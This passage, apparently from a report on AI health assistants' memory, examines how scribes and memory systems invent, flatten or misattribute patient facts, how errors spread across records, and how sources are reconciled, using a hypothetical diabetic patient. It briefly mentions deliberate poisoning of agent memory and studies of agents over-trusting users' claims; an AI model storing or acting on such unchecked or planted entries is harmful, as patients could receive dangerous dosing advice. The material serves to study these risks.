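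Other work reports users' own estimates or examines parts of a note rather than the whole. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British general practitioners who use scribes. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that processes video as well as sound. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians checked AI-written notes sentence by sentence.

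| Source | Sample | Error rate | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 drafts from real visits, rated by the treating physician | Omissions in 18% of notes, invented content in 11.5%, misplaced or misattributed content in 9.3% | 5.3% of notes had an error that risked serious harm |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 drafts from 142 consultations without real patients | At least one verified error in 31.3% of notes | 476 of 617 graded errors could plausibly change care |
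| *Ambient AI in primary care* | 141 doctors who use scribes | 44% find errors in 10–30% of their documentation | 52% call the errors insignificant or minor |
| *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* | 2,160 data points from simulated medication histories | 2% wrong | Includes a prawn allergy recorded as no known allergies |
| *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, on Asgari and colleagues | 12,999 sentences | 1.47% invented, 3.45% omitted | 44% of the inventions could affect diagnosis or management |

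These rates are hard to compare, partly because they use different units. For example, if errors were independent, an error rate of 1.47% per sentence would mean that about 26% of 20-sentence notes contain at least one invented sentence (1 − 0.9853²⁰).

The reviewer's standard matters even more. When Fox and colleagues repeated the review on a fifth of their notes with a more lenient instruction, the share of possible errors that the model accepted as real rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of these notes contained an error. One clinician upheld 20 of 21 accepted errors and another upheld 12 of 12, but both also judged every rejected error they saw to be real. The 31.3% rate is therefore probably too low, unless clinicians tend to agree with whatever a reviewer flags. But the scribes had no access to a patient record, which might have prevented invented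 identities and dates. The rate without those errors was 24.8%.

All these figures describe drafts, but an assistant usually imports the version the clinician signed. At Davis, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 of 960 drafts (15%) unchanged. Some of those drafts needed no changes, and nobody counted the errors that remained after signing. Mistakes may also be more common when our patient takes her father to his appointments, since 38% of the British doctors reported more errors with several patients or carers in the room.

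### Errors that start in conversation

Patients sometimes give false information by mistake. Our patient might type 42 units instead of 24, or give last year's HbA1c as this year's. Even accurate reports can mislead an assistant if they are selective. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PIA*, describe a memory system that the South Korean internet company Naver runs behind a consumer health assistant. In a small pilot on simulated data, eight of the nine recorded nights of sleep were bad, because people mention sleep when it goes wrong. If our patient mentions her blood pressure only when it is high, an assistant that averages those readings will store a figure well above her true average.

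Software that extracts facts from a chat can introduce errors of its own. For example, it may store "I think penicillin may have given me a rash as a child" as "allergic to penicillin". In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) fed ordinary work conversations to two memory products, mem0 and LangMem. Both stored a passing remark about a colleague's promotion as a firm fact in all four sessions where nobody later corrected it. In a related test, five models decided whether to grant the colleague access to restricted files. They wrongly granted access for 81% of requests when their notes stated her access level plainly, and for 0% to 40% when the same statement included "probably". These tests are small, but they suggest that deleting one cautious word can change a decision.

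*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar effects in 1,600 tasks, none about health, with 16 models. In 38.8% of runs, the saved note gave a user's claim more authority than the user had. Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% where it had not, though part of that gap may be because some claims were more persuasive than others. Newer models did better. GPT-6 Sol's overall failure rate was about 13% to 15%, compared with more than 50% for GPT-5.5.

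A model can also store its own inference as a fact. "Takes metformin" may become "has type 2 diabetes", which is true of our patient but not of a woman who takes the drug for polycystic ovary syndrome. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) describes a subtler problem, in which the conversation supports each fact but not the connection between them. Suppose our patient took ibuprofen in March and her eGFR fell in April. An entry saying that ibuprofen damaged her kidneys would add a causal link that no doctor has established.

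The assistant's own suggestions can also become false entries. If it suggests taking lisinopril at bedtime and the patient changes the subject, the software may still store "takes lisinopril at bedtime". Chen, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), using pairs of everyday conversations in which the user accepted a suggestion in one version and ignored it in the other. A correct agent would act on the accepted suggestion and ask about the ignored one. Across four fairly small models and four memory systems, the best combinations got both right in 23% of pairs. Models given the full conversation scored between 3% and 14%.

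Someone can also add a false entry on purpose. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that such an entry can influence many later conversations.

There is very little evidence on how often false entries get into real patients' records, persist or are corrected. In *Multicall Memory in an AI Care Agent for Chronic Care Management*, Sanz Ausin, Chaurasia and colleagues analysed 4,415 phone calls between patients and an AI agent from Hippocratic AI. Most of the patients had chronic conditions such as diabetes or hypertension. After each call, a language model added, updated and deleted memories, and a final step screened them for passwords, political views and other sensitive content. That step did not check whether the memories were true, and the researchers could not assess their accuracy.

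### "I skipped my lisinopril this week"

One week in May, our patient leaves her tablets at her father's house and tells the assistant, "I skipped my lisinopril this week," which it records as "stopped lisinopril". She starts taking it again the following Monday and sees no reason to mention it.

Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, measured a similar loss. They gave three models matched statements such as "I am working at Corvida", which suggests that the job may be temporary, and "I work at Corvida". In 210 of 381 pairs, the model stored the first as if it were the second, and it never made only the opposite change. In a separate test, mem0 dropped "for now" from 91 of 128 notes. None of the statements was about medicines, but "this week", like "for now", marks a situation as temporary, and without it our patient's short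 gap looks like the end of a treatment.

In September, she reads that a potassium salt substitute can lower blood pressure and asks whether to try one. The assistant retrieves the false entry "stopped lisinopril", finds no interaction and tells her to go ahead. These products replace some or all of table salt's sodium chloride with potassium chloride. They are a good choice for many people with hypertension but could be dangerous for her, because lisinopril makes the kidneys remove less potassium and hers, with an eGFR of 52, already have less capacity to spare. A quarter teaspoon of some brands contains more than 600 mg of potassium. If potassium builds up in her blood, it can disturb her heart rhythm, sometimes without earlier symptoms. US labelling for lisinopril warns about these substitutes for this reason.

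In June, the assistant repeated the error in a summary of her health. In July, when she asked for help preparing for an appointment, it produced a list of medicines that left out lisinopril. When her blood pressure rose in August, it attributed the rise to stopping the drug and stored that explanation too. A search of her history now finds four entries that agree, so the error no longer looks like a stray remark.

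Agreement between independent sources is strong evidence. Suppose she is initially as likely to have stopped the drug as to be still taking it, and each independent report triples the odds that she has stopped. One report raises the probability to 75%, and four raise it to almost 99%. But the June, July and August entries all derive from the May entry, so the probability should still be 75%.

To recognise when an entry only repeats an earlier claim, the assistant needs the entry's provenance, meaning where it came from, when, and who stated or measured it. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) describes how an unchecked claim from one session can return in a later one as a structured database result, with no new evidence. The MedGraph system of Zhang and colleagues avoids some duplication by merging a repeated mention into the existing entry and increasing a count,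 but a model could mistake a count of four for confirmation that the entry is correct.

### Keeping false entries out

Yoon and colleagues designed PIA to avoid confusions like the one about lisinopril. It records what a patient took separately from changes to her treatment, keeps her exact words, and stores both the date of an event and the date she mentioned it. It accepts a test result only if the test's name exactly matches an entry in a medical dictionary, but the equivalent check for medicines is unfinished. In trials with 20 simulated users, PIA never kept a remark it should have ignored, but it missed about 11% of those it should have kept. In the scenarios designed to test storage, an AI judge found that it stored information correctly 88.3% of the time.

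*A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management* describes HealthJev, an agent with a trained filter, JevGate, that controls what enters part of its memory. In a 90-day test with 20 simulated users based on real hospital records, an AI judge scored each day from 0 to 1 on points such as recall, numerical accuracy, use of the latest values and privacy. HealthJev averaged 0.668, ahead of three other memory systems: MemoryBank (0.634), Mem0 (0.593) and Memp (0.502). ReAct, an agent with no memory, scored 0.510, slightly more than Memp. HealthJev beat MemoryBank for 15 of the 20 users, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time.

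This is encouraging for HealthJev as a whole but weak evidence that its filter, JevGate, keeps out false patient facts. JevGate screens lessons that the agent draws from finished cases, such as a better way to plan dinners. Facts about the patient, including her medicines, go into a different layer of memory. JevGate also has access to the correct answer to a case when it evaluates the lesson, which no assistant could have for a real patient's question. Even with that answer, it matched the reference decision on only 73.5% of 600 test cases, where guessing would give 50%.

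The simulated users were also more reliable than real patients. The researchers took the users' medical facts from the hospital record and checked the numbers. The test included some deliberate misstatements but little of the vagueness of ordinary conversation. No person rated the replies. In a separate set of six medical tasks, HealthJev scored an average of 13.3 percentage points higher than its underlying model, but that model had no tools or memory, so the filter's contribution is unclear.

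A second source may protect better against false entries than a filter does. When Kwon let three models check a false memory against a reliable directory, their wrong decisions fell to zero. Labelling the memory "unverified" helped some models and had no effect on others. Health records are less reliable than that directory, but our patient's clinic lists lisinopril as active, which conflicts with the entry "stopped lisinopril". That is a good reason to ask her whether she still takes it before approving the salt substitute.

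### Correcting every copy

Suppose our patient notices the mistake and tells the assistant, "I never stopped lisinopril." One corrected entry isn't enough, because the error has spread:

| Where the error is | What has to change | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation memory | The May entry and every summary or explanation based on it | The patient |
| Old chats | The conversations that repeat the error, if the assistant can still search them | The patient, by deleting them |
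| Health profile | Lisinopril goes back on the list if the assistant removed it | The patient |
| Clinic's EHR | Any entry based on the July list | Clinic staff |
| Synced record | A new import after the clinic corrects its chart | The clinic first, then the assistant's software |

The July list is the most troublesome copy. If she gave it to her doctor, a nurse may have entered "patient reports stopping lisinopril" in the chart. The assistant will import that entry at the next sync, and its own error will come back attributed to the clinic. Even if she corrects her health profile that afternoon, the wrong entry may stay in her EHR for months, because OpenAI, for one, does not send profile changes to providers. Disconnecting and reconnecting the clinic would only import the error again.

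An assistant needs a separate label for entries that were never true. If a patient's profile lists a heart attack that she never had, marking it as "no longer current" is misleading because it implies that she once had one, and a past heart attack still affects which drugs a doctor would choose.

Editing an assistant's stored note seems to work better than correcting the assistant in a chat. Mao and colleagues tried both with one model, MiniMax-M3, in two agent frameworks. Even editing the note reduced later reliance on the claim only from 36.3% to 30.3% in one framework and from 37.9% to 31.6% in the other. Some of the remaining failures are probably unrelated to memory, since models also agreed with claims they had never saved.

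If the assistant deletes all trace of an error, the next import may restore it, and the assistant will have no sign that the patient has already rejected it. A short record such as "never stopped lisinopril, corrected by patient on 12 September" would prevent this, although a patient may not want even that much kept about a sensitive false entry. Summaries also need to be corrected. PIA applies a patient's correction to the underlying record and rebuilds its summary of the patient when records change. Hippocratic AI's agent replaces an outdated memory with a new one that combines old and new information. It keeps earlier versions, but a false detail could pass into the combined text.

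### Rights to amend and delete

In the United States, HIPAA gives patients the right to ask a clinic, hospital or insurer to amend a record. The organisation has 60 days to act and may take 30 more if it explains the delay. It can refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete, or if another organisation created the entry and can still correct it. The patient can then add a statement of disagreement. HIPAA does not give patients a right to deletion. Clinics usually attach a correction and leave the original text in place, partly because the chart also documents what clinicians believed when they made a decision. An assistant that imports a corrected chart may therefore still receive the false sentence, and it must recognise the attached correction.

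Most consumer assistants fall outside HIPAA, and OpenAI does not offer the business associate agreement that would extend HIPAA's duties to Health in ChatGPT. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) oversees consumer products instead, and can act against companies that break their privacy promises. Its Health Breach Notification Rule also requires makers of personal health record apps to tell users when someone obtains their data without permission, including when the company shares it without their consent. Neither gives patients the right to have a wrong entry corrected. Some states go further. California lets residents ask larger companies to correct or delete personal information, with exceptions for some medical data, and Washington gives consumers the right to have their health data deleted.

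The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers both clinics and app makers. People can require an organisation to correct inaccurate data about them and complete what is incomplete, and it normally has a month to respond. The right to deletion has exceptions for healthcare and public health, so a hospital can often refuse to erase an entry that it must still correct. Opinions are harder to challenge. If a doctor suspected heart failure in 2019, the note of that suspicion is accurate even if the patient never had the disease, and she may only be able to have the later scan result added. The organisation must also tell everyone it shared the data with about a correction, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If our patient lived in the EU, the app's maker would have to correct "stopped lisinopril" in its own systems and notify any company it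 had sent the entry to. It would not have to notify the doctor, because the patient handed over the July list herself.

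## Combining sources: whose data it is and which source to believe

An assistant that reads several sources will often find entries that don't fit together. One entry gives our patient's glargine dose as 24 units, and another gives it as 30. Her meter showed a fasting glucose of 130 on the morning that a laboratory reported 7.2. Her clinic lists lisinopril as active, but she says she stopped it.

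Each of these conflicts needs a different check. The 30 units are her father's dose, so the assistant needs to check whose data each entry is (identity). The two glucose values are the same amount in different units, so it needs to convert them to the same unit before comparing them (comparability). Only the lisinopril entries require it to decide which source to believe (authority). An assistant that skips the first two checks might prefer the newer insulin entry and give her father's dose as hers.

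### How health systems match records to people

Australia gives everyone who enrols in Medicare, its public insurance scheme, a 16-digit health number. Services Australia's *Healthcare Identifiers Service Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) reports almost 33 million of these numbers and about 900 million electronic look-ups in a year. The United States has no equivalent, partly because Congress has long refused to fund one, so American hospitals match records by comparing names, birth dates, addresses and similar details. According to Pew Charitable Trusts (2017), the county that includes Houston had 2,488 records for "Maria Garcia", 231 of them with the same birthday. Some of those 231 records probably belong to the same woman and others to different women, but a name and birthday aren't enough to tell them apart.

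*Evaluation of real-world referential and probabilistic patient matching* (Grannis, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure for matching patient records. The software puts names and addresses into a standard form, then selects pairs of records that share some details, because comparing every pair would take too long. It scores each field, adds up the scores and counts the pair as a match if the total passes a threshold.

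One common way to set the scores is the Fellegi-Sunter method, in which a field that agrees adds

w = log₂(m / u)

Here m is the chance that a field agrees in two records of the same person, and u is the chance that it agrees in records of two different people. Sex agrees by chance about half the time, so with an m of 0.98, a match on sex adds only about 1 point. A full birth date might agree by chance once in 25,000 pairs, so with an m of 0.95, a match adds more than 14 points. But these rates of chance agreement assume that the two people are unrelated. A father and daughter often share a surname and sometimes an address and phone number, so the usual scores overstate the evidence that their records belong to one person. Matching software therefore needs extra rules for relatives.

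Raising the threshold for matching records increases missed matches, which leave one person with more than one record, but reduces false matches, which combine different people's records. Grannis and colleagues measured both kinds of error on 47 million registrations in Indiana, using 30,000 pairs that human reviewers had judged. A standard scoring program found 63.7% of the true matches. A "referential" program, which also uses credit and government data on people's past names and addresses, found 93.5%. The reviewers could see similar reference data, which may have favoured the second program.

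For both programs, about 99.95% of the declared matches were correct. The referential program declared 159 million matching pairs, however, so even an error rate of 0.04% would mean about 64,000 wrong ones. *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* (Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results for the Fellegi-Sunter method on four Indiana data sources, including newborn screening and death records. Between 80% and 98% of declared matches were correct, depending on the source and the patient's sex. Accuracy tended to be lower where demographic details were missing.

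Missed matches are much more common. Barboi and colleagues cite estimates that 5% to 10% of hospital records are duplicates, mostly because of mistakes at registration. At one large healthcare provider in Luxembourg, switches between married and family names caused 29% of the identity problems, and spelling caused another 29%, according to *Grand Duchy of Luxembourg*, a case study of the national patient index.

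People with chronic illnesses have more chances to acquire a second record at the same hospital. *Epidemiology of Patient Record Duplication*, an analysis of 3 million patients at a US medical centre, found higher odds of a duplicate in patients who were older, had more illnesses or used healthcare more often. The odds were also 35% higher for Black than for white patients, and 48% higher for Hispanic than for non-Hispanic patients. An assistant that connects to only one of our patient's two records could miss half her results.

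It is less clear how much harm duplicate records do. In a study of 12 US hospitals, which BMJ Group summarised in February 2026, 11% of inpatients with duplicate records died in hospital, compared with 2.5% of similar patients with one record. Missing information about allergies or test results could explain some of the difference. But hospitals may be more likely to create a second record for someone who arrives too ill to give their details, and the researchers could not adjust for the number of diagnoses.

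### When two people's records become one

A false match can put a stranger's drugs and diagnoses in a patient's chart, an error hospitals call an overlay. The usual cause, according to Electronic Health Reporter's *Overlays*, is a clerk who selects the wrong patient at registration, changes the personal details and adds a new visit. Staff also create overlays while cleaning up duplicates, by merging similar records that belong to different people. One company that does this cleanup found that up to 1.3% of the possible duplicates it examined between 2012 and 2016 were potential overlays.

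Single entries can also end up in the wrong patient's record. In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a national survey, Swiss physicians described prescribing for the wrong patient because an earlier patient's window was still open, and ordering a CT scan for the wrong person. Matching software can't prevent these errors, because the record is linked to the correct patient and only the new entry was meant for someone else.

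A national number doesn't prevent every mix-up either. iTnews' *Data breaches rise in My Health Record system* reported that 17 of 42 breaches of Australia's national health record in 2017–18 were found in a search for Medicare records that two or more people had been using under one valid number. The *Digital Health annual report* (2025) from the OAIC, the privacy regulator, records 18 breach notifications about the system in 2024–25, all from healthcare providers, but does not give their causes.

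In the United States, new rules cover apps that fetch records through TEFCA, a national exchange network. The Sequoia Project's *Exchange Purpose (XP) Implementation SOP* (2026), in force since 3 August, requires an approved company to verify the user's identity before the app's first request. A hospital can then either direct the patient to its own login, for which a possible match is enough, or release records without a login if the verified details match exactly one patient. From 1 January 2027, an app that uses the route without a login must compare the details the hospital returns with its own before it requests any records, and stop if they don't match.

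The American Hospital Association objected to an earlier draft in *AHA Comments on TEFCA Individual Access Procedure* (2026), arguing that nobody had validated the proposed matching method and that patients would make errors when entering their details by hand. The final rules let each hospital use its own matching policy. The extra comparison should reduce false matches, but it will probably also turn away some patients who have moved house or changed their name.

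If a user reports receiving someone else's data, the app must notify the source and purge the data. A record-keeping assistant should also purge any memory or summary that drew on it. Health in ChatGPT has the patient sign in to each hospital's portal, so she is unlikely to connect a stranger's chart. Signing in doesn't help if her own chart already contains a stranger's entries. She may be best placed to notice these. If the chart lists warfarin, for example, she knows whether she has ever taken it.

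### Her father's insulin

The assistant can also mix up two people itself, even when every hospital record is correct. Suppose our patient writes, "Dad's doctor has put his glargine up to 30. Should he still have a snack at bedtime?" The assistant answers sensibly and stores "glargine 30 units". Following OpenAI's advice to use a separate account or project for a relative would have prevented this, but few people would think to do that for a single question. A month later she has a stomach bug, barely eats for two days, takes less insulin for two nights, and then asks what her usual dose was. The assistant tells her 30 units, a quarter more than she normally takes.

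Health conversations often involve relatives, so MedMemoryBench included sessions about them. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (Deng and Sinchaisri, 2026) measured how often a system mixed up facts about different people outside medicine, using facts such as meeting times and colleagues who shared a first name. The system kept one current value for each fact, and none of its 1,200 test prompts contained an outdated value, but 145 (12.1%) contained a fact about the wrong person. All 145 errors occurred in the 223 requests where the name was ambiguous. In 94 of the errors, the right fact ranked first and the wrong person's fact ranked lower, so checking only the top result would have missed the error.

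Keeping one current value per fact, which works well against outdated entries, can make a mix-up worse. If the assistant files the father's 30 units under her insulin dose, it treats the entry as an update and replaces her own 24 units. When Deng and Sinchaisri deliberately misfiled 5% of updates, 6.1% of requests lost their current value, and when they misfiled 20%, 22.5% did. Four language models recognised more than 98% of genuine updates in this test, more than a simple rule did. However, they left fewer prompts free of errors than the rule because they occasionally merged separate facts.

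Every entry therefore needs to record whose it is as well as the value. FHIR links each entry to a patient and has a separate type for family history. A note from a chat may identify the person only by "his" or "Dad's", and a summary can easily drop that word. The assistant shouldn't discard everything about other people, because a father's diabetes is part of the user's family history. But an insulin dose always belongs to one person, and if the wording leaves any doubt, the assistant can ask whose it is before storing it.

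### Values that differ without disagreeing

Once the assistant knows that two values belong to the same patient, it has to check that they measure the same thing. American meters report glucose in mg/dL, and most other countries use mmol/L. One mmol/L is about 18 mg/dL, so 7.2 mmol/L is roughly 130 mg/dL. But a 7.2 recorded without a unit could also be an HbA1c of 7.2%. Both would be believable for our patient, but a fasting glucose of 7.2 mmol/L is on target, while an HbA1c of 7.2% corresponds to an average glucose of about 160 mg/dL.

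Some results with the same name and unit aren't comparable. Laboratories calculate eGFR from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and many US laboratories changed their equation after 2021. For a 62-year-old woman with a creatinine of 1.18 mg/dL, the 2021 equation gives an eGFR of 52. The 2009 equation gives 49, or 57 with the adjustment it applied to Black patients. A drop from 57 to 52 could come entirely from the change in equation. An assistant that has the creatinine results can recalculate both values with one equation.

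Blood pressure readings depend on where and how people take them. European guidelines treat 140/90 in the clinic as equivalent to about 135/85 at home. If our patient's readings go from 140 at the clinic in spring to 135 at home in summer, her blood pressure may not have changed. A cuff that is too small for her arm can add 5 to 20 points to a reading.

Glucose sensors and finger-prick meters can also give different readings. A sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, which lags behind the blood by several minutes. If glucose is rising by 2 mg/dL a minute after breakfast, a ten-minute lag makes the sensor read 20 mg/dL lower than the meter. Lying on the sensor at night can produce a false low, which might lead someone to cut an insulin dose that was right. Meters can be wrong too. A common accuracy standard allows an error of 15% either way, so readings of 115 and 145 are both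 acceptable when the true value is 130. Software that adjusts insulin, such as UpDoc, needs rules for which imported readings to accept.

Medicines raise the same problem, because one drug can have several names. Lantus and Basaglar are both brands of insulin glargine, so a list with both could mean that a pharmacy switched brands or that she is injecting two doses. Standard codes for drugs and tests help the software recognise such pairs, but they don't specify which test results are normal. In the live database behind PIA, Yoon and colleagues found that 99.7% of 16,122 test results had a standard name but only 66.6% had a reference range.

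New sources use their own ranges for test results. *Function Launches Health Data Connector for ChatGPT, Claude, and Perplexity* (Pennic, 2026) reports that Function Health members can now take results from more than 160 laboratory tests into those three assistants. The company says that over 80% of members have at least one result outside the optimal range. A high percentage is expected even among healthy people, because a normal range usually covers 95% of them. With 160 independent tests, almost every healthy person would have at least one result outside the normal range. If Function marks a result as out of range and her clinic calls it normal, they may have the same number and be using different ranges.

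Ordinary code can do these conversions more reliably than a language model. The assistant should also keep the original number, unit and method so that someone can check the conversion.

### The patient's word and the clinic's record

The lisinopril conflict remains after both checks. *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (Pugh, Yang et al., 2026) notes that general-purpose memory systems usually edit older facts to fit the user's latest statement. There is a good case for this, because the patient knows what she actually takes, she can report changes made by any doctor in any health system, and charts are often months behind.

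The clinic's record has the advantage that a professional or a laboratory produced each entry close to the event, usually with a dose, a code and a date. Patients forget drug names, confuse doses and speak loosely, as in the earlier example, "I skipped my lisinopril this week".

A patient is usually a better source than her chart on whether she has stopped a medicine. If she says she gave up lisinopril in September because of a cough, that is better evidence of what she takes than a chart that shows only what a doctor ordered. But her statement doesn't cancel the prescription, and her doctor still believes she is taking the drug. The doctor could offer a different type of drug that rarely causes a cough, but only if someone tells the clinic she has stopped.

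With allergies, the assistant should sometimes trust the clinic's record over the patient's latest statement. Suppose a patient's chart records a severe reaction to penicillin in 1998, but she now says, "I'm not allergic to anything." She may have outgrown the allergy, or she may have forgotten the reaction. If she is still allergic, penicillin could kill her, so the assistant should keep the warning until a clinician has looked into it. But if she reports a new reaction from last month that no clinic has recorded, the assistant should believe her at once, because ignoring a real allergy could kill her.

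So the assistant shouldn't always trust the same source. It should consider who was in a position to know the fact and how much harm a mistake could do, which depends on what she is asking. If it is unclear whether she takes lisinopril, the safe assumption before recommending a potassium salt substitute is that she does. When she asks why her blood pressure is up, the assistant needs to consider that she may not be taking it. To do both, it has to keep both entries instead of overwriting one.

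The alternative is to keep both, each with its provenance. For lisinopril, the combined record might look like this:

| Source and date | Entry | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic's EHR, March | Lisinopril ordered, status active | Her doctor wants her to take it |
| Pharmacy, June | 90 tablets collected | She had enough to last until September |
| Patient, 10 December | "I stopped it in September because of the cough" | She is not taking it |
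| Home monitor, October to December | Average blood pressure higher than in summer | Fits with stopping, but has other possible causes |

These entries hardly conflict. Together they describe a woman who stopped a prescribed drug without telling her doctor, which is more useful than either "active" or "stopped" alone. As a further precaution, PIA, a system by Yoon and colleagues, stores values as the source gave them and keeps labels such as "abnormal" separate. It writes new interpretations for each request and doesn't save them, so an old interpretation can't later be mistaken for evidence.

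If the record keeps both entries, someone or something still has to reconcile them. A model that receives two contradictory entries with no explanation may pick the wrong one, as happened with the ibuprofen entries that LightMem retrieved. A short status line would help, for example "prescribed; patient reports not taking since September; clinic not yet told".

### Verily's two-stream design

Pugh and colleagues at Verily, a health technology company, built a system that keeps what a patient says and what her medical record shows in separate streams and looks for conflicts between them. After each of her messages, a language model lists what has changed as dated notes to insert, update or delete. The record stream is a read-only summary of her FHIR record, with her conditions, medicines, allergies and latest results.

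The model then compares every new or changed note with that summary and chooses one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Meaning | Example for our patient |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The note fits the record | She takes metformin, and the record lists it |
| Contradiction | The note conflicts with the record | She has stopped lisinopril, but the record lists it as active |
| Gap | The note contains something medically important that the record lacks | She takes ibuprofen for her knee |
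| No clinical relevance | The note has no bearing on the record | She prefers to walk in the morning |

For a contradiction or a gap, the model also rates the severity as low, medium or high, and cites the FHIR entries involved. A separate yes-or-no flag marks an immediate safety risk. Taking half the prescribed dose, for example, might rate only medium for severity but still need urgent attention. The instructions include a warning that older records may be out of date, but the model has to infer that an old medicine list deserves less trust while an old allergy still counts. The system reports the conflict without deciding who is right, and the product's designers choose whether to ask the patient, alert a clinician or wait for the next visit.

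To test this, the researchers took 432 real text-message sessions between 26 patients and human health coaches. The sessions came without medical records, so the researchers generated a plausible record for each patient. They also had a language model write 243 more sessions, each with a planted discrepancy for the system to find, bringing the total to 675. Of the planted discrepancies, 83 counted as safety-critical.

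They ran the comparison step twice, first with reference notes and then with the notes that the system had extracted itself:

| | Reference notes | System's own notes |
|---|---|---|
| All planted discrepancies (243) | 84.4% detected | 70.8% detected |
| Safety-critical ones (83) | 86.7% detected | 75.9% detected |
| Detected, with at least one correct FHIR entry cited | 76.5% | 62.6% |

The paper reports the difference in the first row as a 13.6% loss, but it is a loss of 13.6 percentage points. The full system lost 39 detections and gained 6, a net loss of 33 out of 243. Measured against the 205 discrepancies that the comparison step found with reference notes, the loss is 16%. The full system also missed 20 of the 83 safety-critical discrepancies.

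Only the notes changed between the two runs, so extraction probably caused the loss. For example, a patient with a recorded peanut allergy said that some peanut butter bars looked good and that she wasn't allergic to anything major. The extracted note recorded only that she was considering a snack such as a protein bar, so the comparison step reasonably classed it as irrelevant. In another case, the note did record that a patient had stopped lisinopril because of dizziness, and the system reported a high-severity contradiction.

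Extraction also captured a smaller share of the facts patients stated when their histories contained more messages (correlation −0.46). That is a concern for an assistant meant to run for years, although 26 patients are too few to estimate how steep the decline is.

The study can't give a false-alarm rate, because the pat
records were invented. On the real coaching sessions, the system produced 1,124 results and classed 16.6% of them as gaps, about seven per patient. The researchers reviewed these gaps and judged them to be genuine medical content, such as a change of medicine. But a drug that a patient really took could easily be missing from the invented record, and with the patient's true record, the same remark might have been an agreement. The system reported no contradictions in these sessions, which the researchers take as a sign that it doesn't make conflicts up. It could equally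 mean that the system underuses that label, which it applied to only 29 of the 205 planted discrepancies it found. The detection rates are also generous, because any flag in the right session counted, even if it wasn't about the planted problem.

The severity ratings seem too unreliable to use for deciding who gets an urgent call. They matched the expected label in 28.0% of the planted cases, whereas rating every case "low" would have matched 49%. The expected labels may be wrong, since a language model assigned them and no clinician checked them. The main results come from GPT-4o, an old model. GPT-5.4 wrote more faithful notes but was more cautious about reporting discrepancies, and the full system found only 56.4% of them when it used this model. Current models may do better or worse, so a developer would have to repeat the test with each new model, preferably on real conversations and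 the same patients' real records.

### When a source is missing

Reconciliation can only compare the sources that the assistant has. Suppose our patient asks whether to raise her glargine dose. The assistant checks her records for episodes of severe low blood sugar, which would be a reason not to raise it, and finds none. But paramedics treated her for one in August while she was visiting another state, and their record never reached her clinic.

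An empty search is some evidence that she had no severe low, and the evidence is stronger when the connected sources cover more of such events. If 10% of patients like her have a severe low in a given year and her sources would show 60% of them, an empty search reduces the probability from 10% to about 4% (0.04 ÷ 0.94). If the sources would show 90%, it falls to about 1%. An assistant seldom knows its coverage, which can drop without any visible sign if the hospital fails to match her to her records.

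An empty allergy list has the same ambiguity. "No known allergies" means that someone asked and the patient said no, while a blank field may mean that nobody asked. The assistant should never turn a blank into "no known allergies". The same goes for gaps in home readings. Yoon and colleagues found that people mostly report their sleep when it is bad, so they began to record how many days the reports cover and to treat the other days as missing, not as normal.

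Language models also tend to fill gaps with plausible details. *MemGuard* (2026), a paper on errors in AI memory, gives the example of a model that retrieves only that a user is managing a chronic condition, then answers that the user takes metformin daily. PIA avoids a related error by returning "no result" when a request names a drug or test that isn't in the store, because the closest match would be a different drug or test. For the question about glargine, a safe reply would say that the clinic's records show no severe lows, name the period they cover, and ask whether anyone has treated her for low blood sugar elsewhere.

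## From a stored entry to a dose or treatment instruction

Suppose our patient mistypes her nightly glargine dose and the assistant stores 42 units instead of 24. If she asks how basal insulin works, the error doesn't affect the answer. If she asks for a medicine list to take to her doctor, the list will be wrong, but she or the doctor will probably notice. If she asks how much to inject tonight, the assistant answers "44 units", and she injects that much, she could have a seizure in her sleep.

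The harm the entry does depends on how directly the assistant tells her what to do, how badly the action could hurt her, and whether anyone or anything checks the answer before she acts. Automated insulin delivery leaves little room for a person to check, because software adjusts the pump by itself. ACP's *ADA's Standards of Care for 2026 released* (2025) reports that the American Diabetes Association no longer recommends any treatment prerequisites for starting it. Our patient uses a pen, so she at least sees the dose before she injects.

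### The main harms in diabetes and hypertension

Severe low blood sugar, which is low enough that the person needs someone else's help, is the fastest of the harms. Below about 70 mg/dL, people often sweat, shake or feel hungry. As glucose falls further, they can become confused, have a seizure or lose consciousness, and someone who is asleep may miss the early signs. The association's 2026 standards, which Novo Nordisk's *ADA* reproduces, advise most adults to spend less than 4% of their time (about 58 minutes a day) below 70 mg/dL. For older adults in poor health, the limit is 1% (about 14 minutes).

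Too much blood pressure medicine can make a person dizzy on standing, and a fall can break a hip. An outdated entry could easily lead to too high a dose. Suppose our patient stopped lisinopril in September but her list still shows it. Her home readings are high, so the assistant concludes that the dose is too low and suggests doubling it. If she restarts at twice her old dose, her blood pressure may drop much further than intended.

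Kidney injury often results from a combination of causes. Vomiting or diarrhoea dehydrates the patient, lisinopril reduces the pressure inside the kidneys' filters, and ibuprofen narrows the vessels that supply them. Doctors often tell patients to pause lisinopril during such an illness, but an assistant can't remind her to do so if its records don't show that she takes it.

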